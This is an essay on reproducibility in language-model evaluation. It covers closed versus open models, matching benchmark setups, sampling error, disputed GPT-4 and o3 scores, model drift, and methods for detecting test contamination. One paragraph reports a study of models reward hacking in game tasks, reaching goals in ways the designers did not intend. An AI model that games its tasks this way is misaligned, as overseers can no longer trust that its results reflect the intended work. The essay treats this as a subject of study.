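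OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own internal code. Using private code makes sense because it is unlikely to appear in training text from the web. But outsiders don't have that code, so they can't calculate the loss of GPT-4 or any other model on the same test. They also can't train a smaller model in the same way, because OpenAI withheld the training method.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, made such a prediction checkable by registering a forecast before training its largest Delphi model. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was off by less than 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the training run. Marin also gives the model's size (25 billion parameters), data (600 billion tokens) and compute (10²³ operations). The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 9 × 10²² operations, which is close to the reported figure.

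*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a second forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion at a time. The finished model's loss was lower, which is a better result but strictly a miss for the forecast.

An accurate forecast of loss is less informative about what a model will be able to do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that averaging loss discards information that would help predict scores on particular tasks. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, but Rogers and Luccioni point out in *Position* that OpenAI had chosen the test in advance and worked to make the model's training predictable. They add that on tests nobody had planned for, researchers sometimes couldn't predict a model's results even from a model with half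 the compute.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) followed 255 models trained with matched amounts of compute and found that risks related to capability and influence increased during training, while adversarial risks did not. The project released all its models, so other researchers can check this pattern.

### What closed and open models can support

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (James Michaelov and nine colleagues, March 2026) considers the problem from the perspective of a researcher choosing a model. It identifies three obstacles to drawing conclusions from a closed model, which takes in text and returns text through a hidden process.

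A company can change or withdraw its model, so a finding may apply only to the model as it was on the day of the experiment. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They know of no company that lets users specify an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives assurances that it will do both.

The credit assignment problem arises because customers use a product built around a model. The product may add hidden instructions to each question, search the web, use a calculator or filter the answer. If it does well at arithmetic, that may be entirely because of the calculator.

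Text output leaves out much of what researchers want to measure (the information restriction problem). Suppose Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world by comparing the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which would work, and "water", which wouldn't. A closed model's output may include neither word. The researcher could ask the model which word is more sensible, but that is a different test, and it favours models with more training in answering questions.

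Michaelov and colleagues rate closed and open-weight models for six purposes. The last column of the table below comes from their discussion of what training data, code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can add.

| Purpose | Closed model | Open-weight model | What a fully open model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Producing a solution that others can verify | Yes | Yes | Little |
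| Measuring how a model behaves | In principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes | A check for test questions in the training data |
| Comparing models | In principle, if the model can also be separated from the product | Yes | The same check for each model |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | In principle, if the outputs also include enough information | Yes | A way to trace the effects of training data |
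| Explaining behaviour from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes | The data and code that such work may require |

The framework is convincing about closed models but slightly overstates how well outsiders can explain open-weight ones. Its definition of explanation includes finding out whether a design choice or the training data caused a behaviour, and outsiders can't do that with the weights alone. Michaelov and colleagues concede this later when they warn that unknown overlap between training and test data can badly distort results. To check why an open-weight model gives fewer harmful answers than its predecessor, an outsider would still need to know how the developer trained both.

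A mathematical proof is the clearest example of a result from a closed model that outsiders can check, because a mathematician can verify it without trusting its source. A claim that the model found the proof without human help would need separate evidence.

Researchers make heavy use of model weights when they have them. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights.

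### The case against closed baselines

Rogers's rule is that no one should have to compare a new method with a closed model, because the comparison can't show whether the method works. Suppose a researcher changes the transformer's design and the new model beats GPT-4 on some test. The researcher can't rule out that GPT-4 already uses the same change, or that size, data or luck made the difference. If the new model loses, the same doubts apply. Rogers concludes that GPT-4 could show only that some unknown combination of methods and data reaches a certain level. That may encourage other researchers to aim higher.

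Rogers is also wary of papers showing that a closed model can or can't do something. A language model trained on many chess games will naturally produce plausible moves, yet people reported with surprise that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. Reports of failures give the company free examples for its next training round, and it may fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Rogers still considers independent analysis of commercial products necessary, and recommends studying their effects on users, which a company can't patch as easily.

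A paper that leaves out the best available system can make a mediocre method look good, so Rogers would have it claim only an improvement over the best open model. That is fair for a paper about a scientific idea. But a hospital choosing software needs to know how well the closed product performs, whatever the reasons for its performance, and Rogers's rule was not meant to prevent such testing.

Taken literally, the rule also excludes many downloadable models, because Rogers's definition of openness requires documented training data. A year later, in *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni were more lenient and recommended "open-source or at least open-access" models, including Meta's Llama family. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, has since made part of the argument policy by telling reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines.

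### Animals, brains and closed models

A defender of research on closed models could reasonably argue that people can study GPT-4 without knowing how it was built. Biologists have no design documents for the mice they study, and neuroscientists have learned a lot about brains without a record of how any of them developed.

Outsiders should be able to check many claims about a model's behaviour without the missing details, because they can change what goes into a closed model and observe what comes out. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, Gerson and Aditya studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing noughts and crosses and chess against a computer, to learn why models sometimes "reward hack", or reach a goal in a way the task's designer did not intend. They made a model regenerate steps of a game and compared what followed, which let them test whether a particular action had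 affected the outcome. They did this without the weights, although their results are preliminary and they describe work on closed models as inherently limited. Researchers have also studied gender bias in Google Translate from the outside.

Disclosing the missing details wouldn't necessarily let outsiders explain a model's outputs. Rogers and Luccioni wrote in 2024 that even for open models there was no established method for working out how the training text had led to a particular output.

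A laboratory mouse is in some ways much easier for outsiders to study than GPT-4. Two laboratories can order mice of the same strain, and the supplier can't alter the animals during an experiment. Neuroscientists can also record from a brain, stimulate it or damage part of it, whereas OpenAI's customers see only GPT-4's answers. To find out whether an animal learned a skill or was born with it, biologists can raise animals without the relevant experience. Nobody outside OpenAI could run a similar test of how GPT-4 came to play chess.

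The comparison also leaves out that OpenAI, unlike a biologist studying mice, knows how its subject was built and keeps that secret while asking readers to believe its account of the results. Even a biologist who reports that a drug made mice calmer has to name the drug and the dose, however little anyone knows about the mouse.

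## Repeating the reported tests from outside

An outsider who wants to check a published score can often buy access to the model through its API, which takes in questions and returns answers without exposing the model itself. The outsider has to match the model version, questions and test setup, run the test several times, grade the answers, and compare the results with the published score, allowing for chance. The developer may have left out information needed for any of these steps.

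### Choosing the version and the questions

Developers often sell a model under a general name, which may point to different models over time. They also sell it under dated names, such as OpenAI's o4-mini-2025-04-16, that each refer to one fixed version, or snapshot. A tester who uses the general name may be running a newer model than the one in the technical report. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in how researchers recorded model versions and software environments.

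Sometimes outsiders can't get the version that was tested. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put it in second place. Meta said in its announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version, but it released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to please voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

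Outsiders can easily obtain a test's questions if they are public, but the model may have seen them in training. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk, but then only the organisation holding them can repeat the test. FrontierMath is a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems, of which 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders can try the model on those 12, but if their score differs from the reported one, they could infer little about the other 326.

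### Matching the test setup

Epoch AI describes its own FrontierMath setup in enough detail for others to copy it, publishing the full prompt and linking to the code. The model can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It must submit an answer after using 660,000 tokens and can use no more than a million.

Without details of the test setup, a reader can badly misjudge a score. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In December 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% in a different setup.

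In ARC Prize's standard setup, every company's model gets the same bare interface and has to write down any information it will need later. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game again at every move because ARC Prize's software discarded its reasoning. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Turning on the two memory features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons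 fair.

The adapted score is better evidence of what customers can get from the product, since OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT. For comparing models, the standard score is better, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, at 81.2%. Readers need to know which score they are looking at, but ARC Prize's summary table, *Results*, lists GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78% and doesn't indicate that the first comes from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. A reader could easily credit the whole improvement to the newer model.

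Scores also depend on how long the model reasons before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for September's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5% at the low level and 62.7% at the highest. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with the best score at the third-highest level. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9% and included a note that OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort level. Picking the best of several runs favors those that scored well partly by chance. ARC Prize's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so few outsiders could afford to repeat them all.

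Some settings aren't for sale. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its own version of a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5% after first publishing the Astra post. It then told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level customers can't buy, and that it was looking into changing it back.

### How large a gap has to be

Even a perfect copy of the test will usually give a slightly different score. A model generates text partly at random, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of which questions the test happens to include. The model might have scored higher or lower on another set of equally hard questions.

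If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, the typical size of this sampling error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 6.8 points either way, so the model's long-run score on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. If a second model takes a separate test of the same length, both scores have this error, and the margin on the gap between them is about 9.6 points.

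| Number of questions | Margin for a score of 60% | Gap between two models that chance would rarely produce |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | 19.2 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 1.4 points |

Smaller gaps can be evidence of a real difference if both models answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap. Suppose one model gets 60% on 200 questions and another gets 65%. If they disagree on just 14 questions, and the second model is right on 12 of those, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, and a gap of five points is probably real. If they disagree on 60 questions, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. Outsiders can't calculate the standard error from the two percentages alone, so the developer has to publish which questions each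 model got right.

A few questions can change the score on a short test substantially. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within about a day. Claude Fable 5.1's score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. The published scores match 36, then 32, then 34 right answers out of the other 41 for Fable 5.1, and 40 for Astra. The margin of error for 34 out of 41 is about 11.5 points either way, which is larger than any of these changes.

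An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version, setup and run. On Tier 4, a few percentage points is one or two problems.

Readers can't make the same calculation for Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) because the system card doesn't give the number of test items, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini. OpenAI changed the reported rate from 4.2% to 2% and back. At 4.2%, the margin of error would be 1.8 points with 500 items and 0.6 points with 5,000.

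### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the multiple-choice score, the essay score and the ranking against human test-takers.

Martínez could closely follow the original multiple-choice test because Katz and colleagues, who had given GPT-4 the exam, had published their method in a separate paper. GPT-4 averaged 75.6% over 50 trials, almost matching the original 75.7%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, made no significant difference.

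GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. If Katz and colleagues hadn't published their prompts, Martínez could have got either result and been unable to tell whether the original was wrong.

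Martínez could not confirm the essay score of 140 out of 200. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide, train for the job and practise on the same blind sample of essays until their scores agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland, whose exact scores are unknown. Their initial grading wasn't blind, though they also gave blinded samples to independent lawyers. API access to GPT-4 does little to settle the score, because the doubt is about the graders.

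GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends on which test-takers it is compared with. OpenAI's report cited official score distributions for other exams but gave no source for the bar exam percentile. The best clue was a footnote by Katz and colleagues about a chart from a recent exam. Martínez found that a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois did put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than July test-takers.

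| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had to estimate the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298 points, and 31% score below 270, the commonest pass mark. Taking out those who failed leaves GPT-4 ahead of 31 of every 69 people, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

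VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. The exact percentiles are open to argument, but it is hard to defend a comparison with a group of mostly people who have already failed, particularly as OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative. OpenAI could have avoided most of the disagreement by naming the chart it used.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

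In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model built for long reasoning, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which made the test, published its own result of about 10% for the version OpenAI had released, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

Sampling error can't explain the 15-point gap. If OpenAI used the 180 problems available in late 2024 and Epoch used its later set of 290, the gap is about four times its standard error. That leaves differences in the model, the computing budget, the surrounding software and the questions. Epoch listed the last three as possible reasons, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025).

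The change in the question set alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the later set of 290 problems kept the original 180, a model that solved a quarter of the originals, or 45, would have scored 15.5% on the later set even if it failed every new problem. At least some of the gap would then have to come from the model or the way it was run.

There is good evidence that the model had changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said every released version used less computing power than the version it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize also found the public model did much worse on its reasoning tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had adjusted the released model to make it cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

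But nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each difference mattered. The smaller o3-mini had raised the same problem, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Epoch suggested similar reasons and added, "We lack full insight into their methods" (*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*). If OpenAI had briefly described the software and computing budget it used, Epoch could have tried to reproduce the higher scores.

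OpenAI was also more closely connected to the test than readers knew, because it had paid Epoch AI to write 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know this, and that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. Epoch got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and even then it didn't explain that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions.

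OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder. There is no evidence that it broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot verify that it complied. To address this, Epoch prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Private questions can also hide wrong answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, having changed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Any mathematician could have spotted the mistakes if the problems had been public. Models' scores went up and their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better, but a poor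 measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

### Models that change or disappear

A tester can do everything right and still fail to reproduce a score because the developer has changed the model. In the best-known example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 prime-number questions and told it to think step by step. Its accuracy fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, about what guessing would give.

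The first version of their study had reported a much larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all the numbers in that test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without checking whether any number was prime. They also criticised the programming test, in which the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, and the test did not measure whether the code was correct.

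Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability, but it is enough to mislead someone repeating a test. A grading program written for the March version would have failed good answers from the June version, and the tester would have seen only a lower score.

Using a snapshot avoids most of this until the developer retires it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down the original Codex, an early model for writing code. Researchers had built many published experiments on it. After they protested, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers who applied for access, so some of the experiments could still be repeated, but OpenAI decided who could do so.

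Researchers can protect themselves a little against losing access to a model by saving every question and answer, with the date, model snapshot and settings. Once the model is no longer available, others can't ask it anything new, but they can regrade the saved answers and might catch a mistake like the one with the formatting marks.

### Safeguards that change the answers

A commercial model may also answer differently because of safeguards the developer has put around it. If the product openly refuses a question, the tester can count the refusal separately. A safeguard that passes the question to a weaker model or makes the answer vaguer is harder to notice, because the result looks like an ordinary mistake.

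Suppose a model would get 80% on a test of 200 questions, but a safeguard sends 15% of them, without notice, to an older model that gets only half right. The score becomes 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 50, or 75.5%. The drop of 4.5 points is within the usual margin of error of 5.5 points for a test of that length, so a tester would probably attribute it to chance. Rerunning the test wouldn't help, because the safeguard would affect the same questions each time.

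A tester who suspects this can break the score down by subject. If the model does as well as reported in history and law but much worse in virology and computer security, a safeguard is a likely cause, although the model could also be weaker in those subjects. The developer could resolve this by marking each answer the safeguard affected. The tester could then leave out those 30 questions and compare results on the other 170.

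Developers have good reasons not to explain exactly how a safeguard works, because people would use the explanation to get around it. But marking an answer as affected by a safeguard reveals much less than explaining what triggered it. An attacker could still rephrase a request until the mark went away. A developer worried about that could show the marks only to testers it approves, though outsiders would then need its approval to check a score properly.

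### Testing whether two APIs serve the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a statistical test for whether two services are running the same model. The tester sends both services the same prompts many times and checks whether their answers follow the same pattern, without needing access to either model's parameters.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a city", and one service answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Rome" 30%, while the other gives each answer half the time. Count a pair of answers as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the first service match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the second with probability 0.50. One answer from each service also match with probability 0.50. The test combines these numbers:

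difference = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

If both services gave each answer at the same rate, the difference would be zero. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues counted the positions where two texts had the same character, so similar answers got partial credit.

Real samples will differ a little even if the models are identical. To find out how much, the tester can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two groups and calculate the difference again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference chance tends to produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the services probably don't answer in the same way.

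With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught about 77% of the changes that Gao and colleagues deliberately made, such as storing the parameters less precisely, which saves money. They then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released.

Gao and colleagues could make that comparison because anyone can download and run Llama. A closed model has no public original, so a tester can only compare the service with another seller's version of the same model, or with answers someone saved earlier. These comparisons may reveal that the model has changed, but they can't establish whether the earlier version was the one in the technical report.

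A difference also doesn't prove that the parameters have changed, because a new hidden instruction or a different temperature can alter the answers. If the test finds no difference, there may still be a change that is too small to detect or that affects only subjects the prompts didn't cover. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the right model. Ruling that out would take a cryptographic proof of which model produced each answer.

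## Finding out whether test questions were in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains the test questions. A tester can then use the right version and setup, reproduce the developer's reported score exactly, and still learn little about what the model can do. Suppose a model would otherwise get 60% on a 200-question test, but it has memorised the answers to 40 of the questions. Its score becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100, or 68%. Anyone who repeats the test will also get about 68%, but the model will still get only 60% on new questions of the same kind.

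Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. If the developer withholds the data, outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on them. Researchers who report a result normally have to show that the test questions weren't in the training data, but with a closed model, sceptics have to show that they were. Even if sceptics find no signs of this, the questions may have been in the data.

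### OpenAI's check for GPT-4

According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI checked for contamination by removing spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training text, then searching the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question. If any string appeared, it counted the question as contaminated. It scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score.

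OpenAI found matches in GPT-4's training data for 39% of the questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and for none from the bar exam. On HumanEval, a programming test, 25% of the problems matched, and leaving them out lowered GPT-4's score only from 67% to 65.6%. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results.

On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the questions that matched its training data right and 84% of the others, although memorised answers should have made the matched questions easier. The matched questions may have been harder to begin with. OpenAI also searched only for the questions, not the answers, so some matches may mean only that a reading passage was on the web. Comparing matched with unmatched questions is therefore a poor way to measure how much contamination helped.

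OpenAI acknowledged that its search would miss a question if the training text differed slightly. It also didn't search its RLHF data, because that dataset was much smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question.

### Paraphrased and translated questions

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a paraphrase of a question from GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic. The question is how much Janet earns by selling the duck eggs she has left after breakfast and baking, and the paraphrase keeps the same ducks, numbers and answer. With spaces removed, the longest string the two versions share is the 20-character "muffinsforherfriends", so OpenAI's search for 50 matching characters would miss the paraphrase.

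Yang and colleagues trained small open models on paraphrased test questions, after checking that a string search couldn't detect the paraphrases. The models then scored about as well as GPT-4, or better, on the tests.

| Test | Small model before | After training on paraphrases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
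| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |

Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the score to 80.9%. These are extreme cases, because the models were trained on the paraphrased MMLU test 16 times. But paraphrases can also get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues found paraphrases of 12.8% of HumanEval in a dataset that GPT-3.5 had generated for training other models.

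In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model, for items with the same content as a test question, even if worded differently. They searched all the data from its later training and a 1% sample of the earlier data. They found at least one match for 76% of the problems in a test from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. When they ran OpenAI's 50-character search on the matching pairs, it caught 6.5% of those for Codeforces and 0.3% of those for MBPP.

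Their broad definition of a match includes training items that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea. An AI model made most of the judgments about what matched. One MBPP problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which any student of Python would probably have practised. It is debatable whether a model that has seen this exercise elsewhere has been contaminated or has simply learned to program.

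Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed this. OpenAI didn't check the data from this later stage of training for GPT-4.

Contamination can also raise scores on questions that weren't in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When paraphrases made up only four in 10,000 training items, which they estimate is a realistic rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 or 11 points. They had found no MuSR questions in Olmo's own data, so the experiment shows only how contamination could affect a score.

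If this happens in other models, removing the matched questions from a test doesn't remove the benefit of training on them. A developer could compare the matched and unmatched questions, as OpenAI did, and see no difference even if contamination had raised the scores on both by 20 points. But the effect varied between tests. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the questions added 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other.

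### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Outsiders can sometimes use dates to detect contamination. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so it is unlikely to include contest problems that appeared later. If the model does much better on older problems of the same difficulty, it probably memorised some of them.

In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000.

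But the newer problems might have been harder, even though Codeforces put them in the same category. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. A sudden rise in difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to happen in the same week the training data ended.

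This didn't invalidate OpenAI's own Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems and reported a rating below the 5th percentile. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) studied the same pattern more systematically, using Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It found that GPT models' success on a problem was related to the problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

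The method needs a known training cutoff and many dated questions of similar difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to separate questions by date in the other exams GPT-4 was given. A developer may also continue training a model on newer material after the stated cutoff, and a new exam may reuse old questions.

### A new test that matches the old one

If the old questions have no useful dates, outsiders can write new ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI, a data company, made a new version of GSM8K called GSM1k. People wrote all 1,205 problems without help from a language model. If a model does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the two are equally hard, its GSM8K score is probably inflated.

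The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They paid people to spot one new problem among four old ones. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. GPT-2, which OpenAI released before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both.

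In the revised paper, the largest drop was 8%. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test, GSM1k, at almost every size. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 80%, the margin of error on the drop is roughly three points, so GSM1k can detect a drop of 8 points but could easily miss one of 1 or 2.

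A small gap doesn't prove that the data was clean. OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of GSM8K's practice problems, which are separate from the test questions. It recommended treating GPT-4's 92% as something between a score on an unfamiliar test and a score after training for that test. But GPT-4 did about as well on GSM1k, perhaps because it had learned arithmetic well enough to solve new problems too. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the leading models, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and they thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for just that model.

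A large gap between a model's GSM8K score and its score on new problems can have causes other than a leaked test. The developer may have collected similar problems for training, or tried several versions of the model and kept the one with the best GSM8K score. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust the published score. A drop also doesn't mean that the model can't do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

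### Testing whether a model has memorised the order

Many benchmarks are lists of questions in no particular order. A model trained without the list should assign the published order no higher probability than any other order. If the list was in the training data, the model may have memorised its order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this difference.

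The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and gets the log-probability that the model gives it. This is the logarithm of the text's probability, which is easier to handle than the tiny probability itself. The tester then shuffles the questions m times and gets the log-probability of each shuffled text. If k of the shuffled texts are more probable than the published order, then

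p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −41,200, and only two of 99 shuffles have a higher one, such as −41,190. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. A model that had never seen the list would rank the published order this high only 3% of the time. If 49 of the shuffles had a higher log-probability, p would be 0.5, which is no evidence of contamination.

With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, and someone who tests 100 uncontaminated benchmarks should expect about one result that low by chance. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a second version of the test, which divides the list into, say, 50 groups and compares the published order within each group with the average of its shuffles. If the published order consistently scores higher across the groups, p can become extremely small without millions of shuffles.

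To test this, researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. The second version detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times, each with a p-value below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. A further experiment suggested that a test set has to appear about four times to be detected.

Oren and colleagues then tried the method on four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest sign of it was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a science benchmark, which they considered borderline because they had run dozens of statistical tests.

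*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to tests in many languages and reported contamination in every model tested except the base version of Google's Gemma. But one of these tests, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage. If those questions appear together in the published file, a model could assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues had guarded against such false alarms by also testing BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. They ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before publishing them and to say that they have done so.

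For closed models, the main obstacle is getting log-probabilities for a text the tester chooses. Many companies return only the model's answer, or log-probabilities only for the words in that answer. A developer could make the method practical by returning one number, the log-probability of the submitted text, without revealing any training data. Even then, the method wouldn't detect paraphrases or questions that entered the training data separately.

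### Asking a model to complete the text

Testers without access to a model's log-probabilities can look for memorised text by giving the model part of a question and asking for the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 only the title of a Codeforces problem, and its answer included a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training data.

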